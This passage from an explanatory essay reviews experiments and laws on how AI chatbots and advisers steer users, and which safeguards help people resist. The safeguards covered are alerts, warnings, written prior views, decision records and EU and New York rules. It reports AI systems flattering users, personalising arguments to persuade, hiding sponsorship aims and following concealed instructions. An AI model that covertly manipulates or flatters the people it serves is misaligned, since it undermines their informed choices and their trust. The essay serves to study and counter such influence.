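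Thirty people did this without the dog. Two groups read a briefing on manipulative tactics beforehand, and one also had to write an example. For the other two groups, the dog barked during the conversation, named the tactic it suspected and asked a question about the chatbot's last message. One group could dismiss the alert, while the other had to type a reply before continuing.

| Condition | Took the favoured option | Flagged the manipulative messages |
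|---|---|---|
| No dog | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing an example | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Alert that people could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Alert that required a reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

The dismissable alert reduced compliance by 18 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 8 to 28. Half of the people without the dog chose the more expensive, worse-rated hotel, compared with 13% of those with the dismissable alert. Yet people with the alert flagged hardly any more messages than people without the dog. Afterwards, they rated the presence of manipulative tactics at an average of 3.12 on a seven-point scale, slightly below the 3.51 average among people without the dog.

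People seem to have resisted the manipulation without recognising it, even though the dog had been naming the tactics to them. This is partly because of how the researchers measured recognition, since someone who has just watched the dog bark at a message has little reason to flag it too. The ratings afterwards are harder to explain, but people may not have believed the dog. It barked about 13 times per person, and about four of those barks came at points where the researchers had planned no manipulation. The researchers checked a sample of such messages by hand and found manipulation in only about 2%, so most of those barks were probably false alarms. People may have decided that the dog was unreliable but still read the messages it barked at more carefully.

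The false alarms also raise the question of whether the dog made people more discerning or just more contrary. The compliance figures cover only choices that followed a manipulative message, so they don't measure whether people also turned down good suggestions. The hotel result suggests discernment, since people could look up the ratings and prices and most picked the better hotel. But accepting a sensible suggestion that came with a compliment also counted as compliance, even though refusing it would have helped no one.

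Poonsiriwong and colleagues had expected the compulsory reply to work best. It seems to have done worse than the dismissable alert, but the difference wasn't significant, so it is too early to conclude that making people think is counterproductive. The briefings also deserve a larger trial. They lowered compliance by about 12 points and produced the most flags, but with only 30 people per group, neither result was significant. All of the choices were hypothetical.

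### Noticing personalised advice and following it

In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, 240 people with investing experience ranked the shares of three drug companies and wrote down their reasons. An AI adviser then argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned it, and participants ranked the companies again. The adviser used the same evidence about the companies for everyone, but for half of the participants it tied its arguments to personal facts such as their job, income or home town.

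With these personal arguments, 59.2% of participants changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% without them. By the formula for the probability of causation, at least 41% of the people who changed their ranking after hearing personal arguments would not have done so otherwise. Participants who heard personal arguments also reported more influence, averaging 5.20 on a seven-point scale against 4.46 for the others, so as a group they correctly sensed that the adviser had moved them more. But the two groups didn't detectably differ in how intelligent, trustworthy or correct they thought the adviser was.

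In this experiment, which used no warning or label, recognition of the adviser's influence rose while resistance to it fell. Participants answered the question about influence after they had ranked the companies again, and someone who has just changed a ranking has an obvious reason to say that the adviser influenced them. The experiment therefore shows that people can recognise an influence and still have followed it, but it doesn't show whether recognising it sooner would have helped them resist. Participants also had no particular reason to resist, because the researchers had chosen companies that a sensible investor could rank in any order.

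One group seems to have followed advice against its own judgement. People whose first ranking was furthest from the adviser's moved the most towards it, even though they rated the advice as less right than other people did. They moved more partly because they had further to move.

### Why a warning is hard to use

Suppose someone has quarrelled with her sister, and a chatbot tells her she was right to leave the party early. A banner above the chat warns that the chatbot flatters people. She now knows she may feel more in the right than she should, but she doesn't know by how much, or which of her thoughts came from the chatbot. She may have been right to leave, so if she dismisses everything the chatbot wrote, she could reject a fair point along with the flattery. To correct for the flattery properly, she would have to know how she would have felt after an honest conversation.

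People who know their bathroom scale reads two kilograms too heavy can subtract two kilograms, but if they know only that it is sometimes wrong, they can trust it less without getting a better estimate of their weight. Roughly the same thing happened with the flattering chatbot, whose users trusted it less but kept much the same view of their quarrels.

Ibrahim and colleagues cite research finding that fact-checkers' labels reduce belief in false stories. Each label applies to a particular claim, so readers know what to discard. The dog's alert was more like these labels than a banner is, because it pointed to one message just before a choice, and that may be why it worked. The "Sponsored" labels in the book experiment were also specific, but they marked only the promoted books, not the dull descriptions of the others.

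Ibrahim and colleagues offer further explanations that they did not test. Flattery may work by making people feel understood, and people who saw the warnings felt just as understood as those who did not. Earlier research found that flattery still affects what people do when they recognise it as insincere. People may also accept that chatbots flatter users but assume that this applies only to others, as the work on the bias blind spot would predict. Or a warning may reassure people that they know how the system works, so that they rely on it more.

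Teaching people to spot manipulation has a similar problem. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe five studies with 7,286 people in which training helped participants identify emotional manipulation, but helped them tell true claims from false ones only when they were also reminded to think about accuracy.

### Writing down a view before asking

Other remedies are meant to supply the missing comparison. The simplest is for people to write down what they think before they consult an AI. If the manager writes "museum, in case it rains" and books a boat an hour later, she can see that something changed her mind. Memory is less reliable than a written note. In the 2023 writing experiment, people who had used a biased assistant remembered their earlier opinions as closer to the assistant's than they probably were.

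Writing down a view first should therefore help people recognise AI influence, but the evidence that it helps them resist it is mixed. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that interfaces which make people pause or commit to a judgement before they see an AI's recommendation have reduced overreliance in one-off decisions, more dependably than explanations have. But three similar measures failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations when 373 participants assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In the investment experiment, everyone had recorded a ranking with reasons, and the screen showed it next to the adviser's ranking throughout the conversation, yet 47% changed it. More might have changed it without a written record, but the experiment had no comparison group without one.

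The same experiment suggests that writing first could backfire. The adviser received each person's ranking and reasons, and was instructed to open by stressing the main risk of their favourite company if it disagreed with them. A note gives its writer something to compare with, but a persuasive system that sees the note can use it to argue against her. The manager would do better to keep hers on paper, where the system can't see it.

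Writing first takes a few minutes each time, and people dislike being made to do it. *Annie, Are You Okay?* cites a study in which users gave the worst ratings to the interfaces that most reduced overreliance. A company that designs its assistant by user ratings would probably remove such a step. People who have no view yet will have nothing to write, and many of the analysts in the farm trial might have been in that position. But a blank page would at least have shown them that the agent was about to choose the measure.

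### The best case for each option

Assistants could also be required to make the strongest case for every serious option before recommending one, though this is still a proposal. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that chatbots offer several perspectives or ask questions that help users reason. *Annie, Are You Okay?* recommends showing users how the same evidence can support different rankings, and placing an unpersonalised argument beside the personalised one.

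The book experiment offers some indirect support, since the chatbots that had to conceal their aim described rival books more fairly and sold fewer sponsored ones. But they also personalised less, so the fairer descriptions may not fully explain the lower sales.

The investment experiment is less encouraging, because having both sides on the screen evidently doesn't cancel the effect of an adviser who argues for one of them. Participants could read a written case for and against each company throughout the conversation. The adviser also admitted the strengths of the companies it ranked lower, because doing so makes an argument more persuasive. Of the people who got no personalisation of any kind, 26.7% still changed their ranking. The proposal would need an adviser that argues equally hard for each option, and somebody would have to check that it did.

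An assistant that made five full arguments every time somebody asked about a summer outing would soon lose its users because its answers would be too long. It could also create false balance. In the fund experiment, making the best case for the worse fund would have encouraged people to choose it.

### Records of what the system decided

An operator could keep a record of which choices the AI made and show it to the user. When Kim and colleagues did this with ten people who had planned trips with a chatbot, the largest change was in participants' beliefs about who had done the work. On a five-point scale, the average rating of their own share in carrying out the task fell by 1.8 points, and the chatbot's rose by 0.5. Ratings of who had shaped the goals moved in both directions and changed little on average, with the chatbot getting, if anything, slightly less credit than before. Nine of the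 ten said the record had made them notice something new, and one planned to be "way more specific" in future requests. The study didn't test whether participants went on to follow the chatbot less.

Records can also help people judge how much someone else relied on AI. Two graduate students, acting as teaching assistants, estimated how much two other students had relied on a chatbot for an assignment. After using the analysis, they revised three of their four estimates. They still disagreed about what the evidence meant, and one gave a student a mark of zero while the other left the same student's mark at 100.

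A record of this kind lists what the system chose, but not what would have happened if it had chosen differently, though it could prompt somebody to find out. If the farm report had stated that the agent proposed yield per hectare and that yield per unit of cost was the alternative, the board could have asked for the analysis to be rerun with the other measure. The drawbacks are that somebody has to store private conversations and somebody has to read the record.

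Making an agent announce its choices may also give it more influence. Kim and colleagues ran 288 simulated sessions in which AI systems played both the user and the assistant. Assistants that had to send a message before every action introduced 42.9% of the requirements, compared with 24.5% for assistants that could act silently. Some of the difference may be an artefact, since the software counts a choice more easily when the assistant has stated it. But the user may also take an announced plan as a suggestion and adopt it.

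### Random leans and comparison groups

The remaining proposals would let an operator or a regulator see how far a system is steering people, and might stop many small influences from adding up, but they wouldn't protect the individual user.

Suppose that 20% of offices would book a boat without any assistant. An assistant that favours boats raises this to 28%, and one that favours museums lowers it to 12%. If 10,000 offices all use the first assistant, the boat-hire company gets 800 extra bookings and orders another boat. If the operator instead assigns each assistant to a random half of the offices, total bookings stay at 2,000 and no false trend appears. The operator can also compare the two halves and use the gap of 16 percentage points to measure how strongly its assistants steer offices' choices.

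If each assistant's lean were random, users might also find it easier to recognise influence. Two managers who compared notes would find that their assistants had given different advice, and each would see what else she might have been told, which a banner would not show her. A board that hired a second analyst to check a report would also be more likely to get a different answer.

Researchers already vary leans in this way to measure influence, as in the farm trial and the investment experiment, whose adviser rotated through all six possible rankings. As a safeguard in everyday products, the idea is still only a proposal, and it has drawbacks. The system still steers each user, though not everyone in the same direction. An operator could defend this only for choices like a boat or a museum, because randomly recommending the worse fund to half of all investors would be indefensible. Operators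 also can't randomise a lean they don't know the system has.

An operator can measure a system's influence without deliberately slanting it for anyone by withholding it from some randomly chosen people and comparing their decisions with those of users. Experiments routinely do this, but keeping such a group permanently to check a product in general use goes further. Detecting a shift of 2 percentage points takes about 10,000 people per group, so a company with a million users could do it by leaving out 1% of them, but a firm with 50 employees couldn't learn much this way. The people left out would also lose the system's benefits, and a permanent group would slowly become less useful as the system's effects reached its members through other people.

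### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulation since February 2025, according to the European Commission's guide to the law, *AI Act*. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the ban applies only when a system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The distortion must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

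The European Commission's *Recital 29*, part of the law's preamble, covers both hidden techniques and those that people are aware of but "are not able to control or resist". Because this includes influence that people notice and are still moved by, the law is closer to Klenk's view of manipulation than to Susser and colleagues'. The provider needn't have intended significant harm, and harm that accumulates over time can count. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* adds that the ban can apply even when nobody intended to manipulate.

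The ban would still probably not cover honest, one-sided advice. The agent in the farm trial had instructions to stay honest and argued for defensible options. A regulator might call its hidden instructions deceptive, but would then have to show that choosing one reasonable measure over another caused significant harm. Persuading somebody to take a $7 book is unlikely to count as significant harm either. Under the recital, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, are also not in themselves harmful manipulation. Hidden sponsorship is more likely to break the EU's older rules on unfair commercial practices, which apply with or without AI.

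Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make sure people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious (ai-act-law.eu, *Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*). Providers must also put machine-readable marks on AI-generated output (European Commission, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act*). These duties took effect on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* reports that systems already on the market before August had until 2 December to add the marks. That deadline has now passed.

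The duty to disclose amounts to the plain label that had no detectable effect in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues. But their participants presumably already knew they were talking to a chatbot, so the comparison slightly understates what the law could do. Disclosure would matter far more to people on Reddit who took an AI account for a trauma counsellor. It would do little for the manager, who knows that her assistant is an AI, or for her staff, who deal only with her. A machine-readable mark helps the staff only if it survives copying and editing and they have software that checks for it. Article 50 also requires disclosure of AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, but makes an exception if a person has reviewed the text and takes editorial responsibility. Readers can't tell how careful that review was.

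Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, forbids online platforms from designing their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The law fits marketplaces and social networks better than a chatbot that answers one person in private. Platforms must also explain the main criteria their recommender systems use to rank content. A platform could truthfully list popularity and past clicks, and its users would still not know which way the resulting feed leans. The largest platforms must offer at least one version of their recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling the user. This lets people compare feeds for themselves, although on X, switching the algorithm off had almost no effect on people's political views.

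Under New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, passed in 2025, sellers who use a customer's personal data to set her price must display the notice "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." The notice may help customers recognise the algorithm's influence, but they don't find out what they would have paid without the algorithm or what other customers are paying. The law doesn't cover advice, even when it is one-sided. It also wouldn't help a tenant whose landlord uses software that sets rents from market data rather than the tenant's personal data.

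By contrast, the RealPage settlement's rules on automatic acceptance change the default itself, so they could lower a tenant's rent even if the tenant has never heard of the software.
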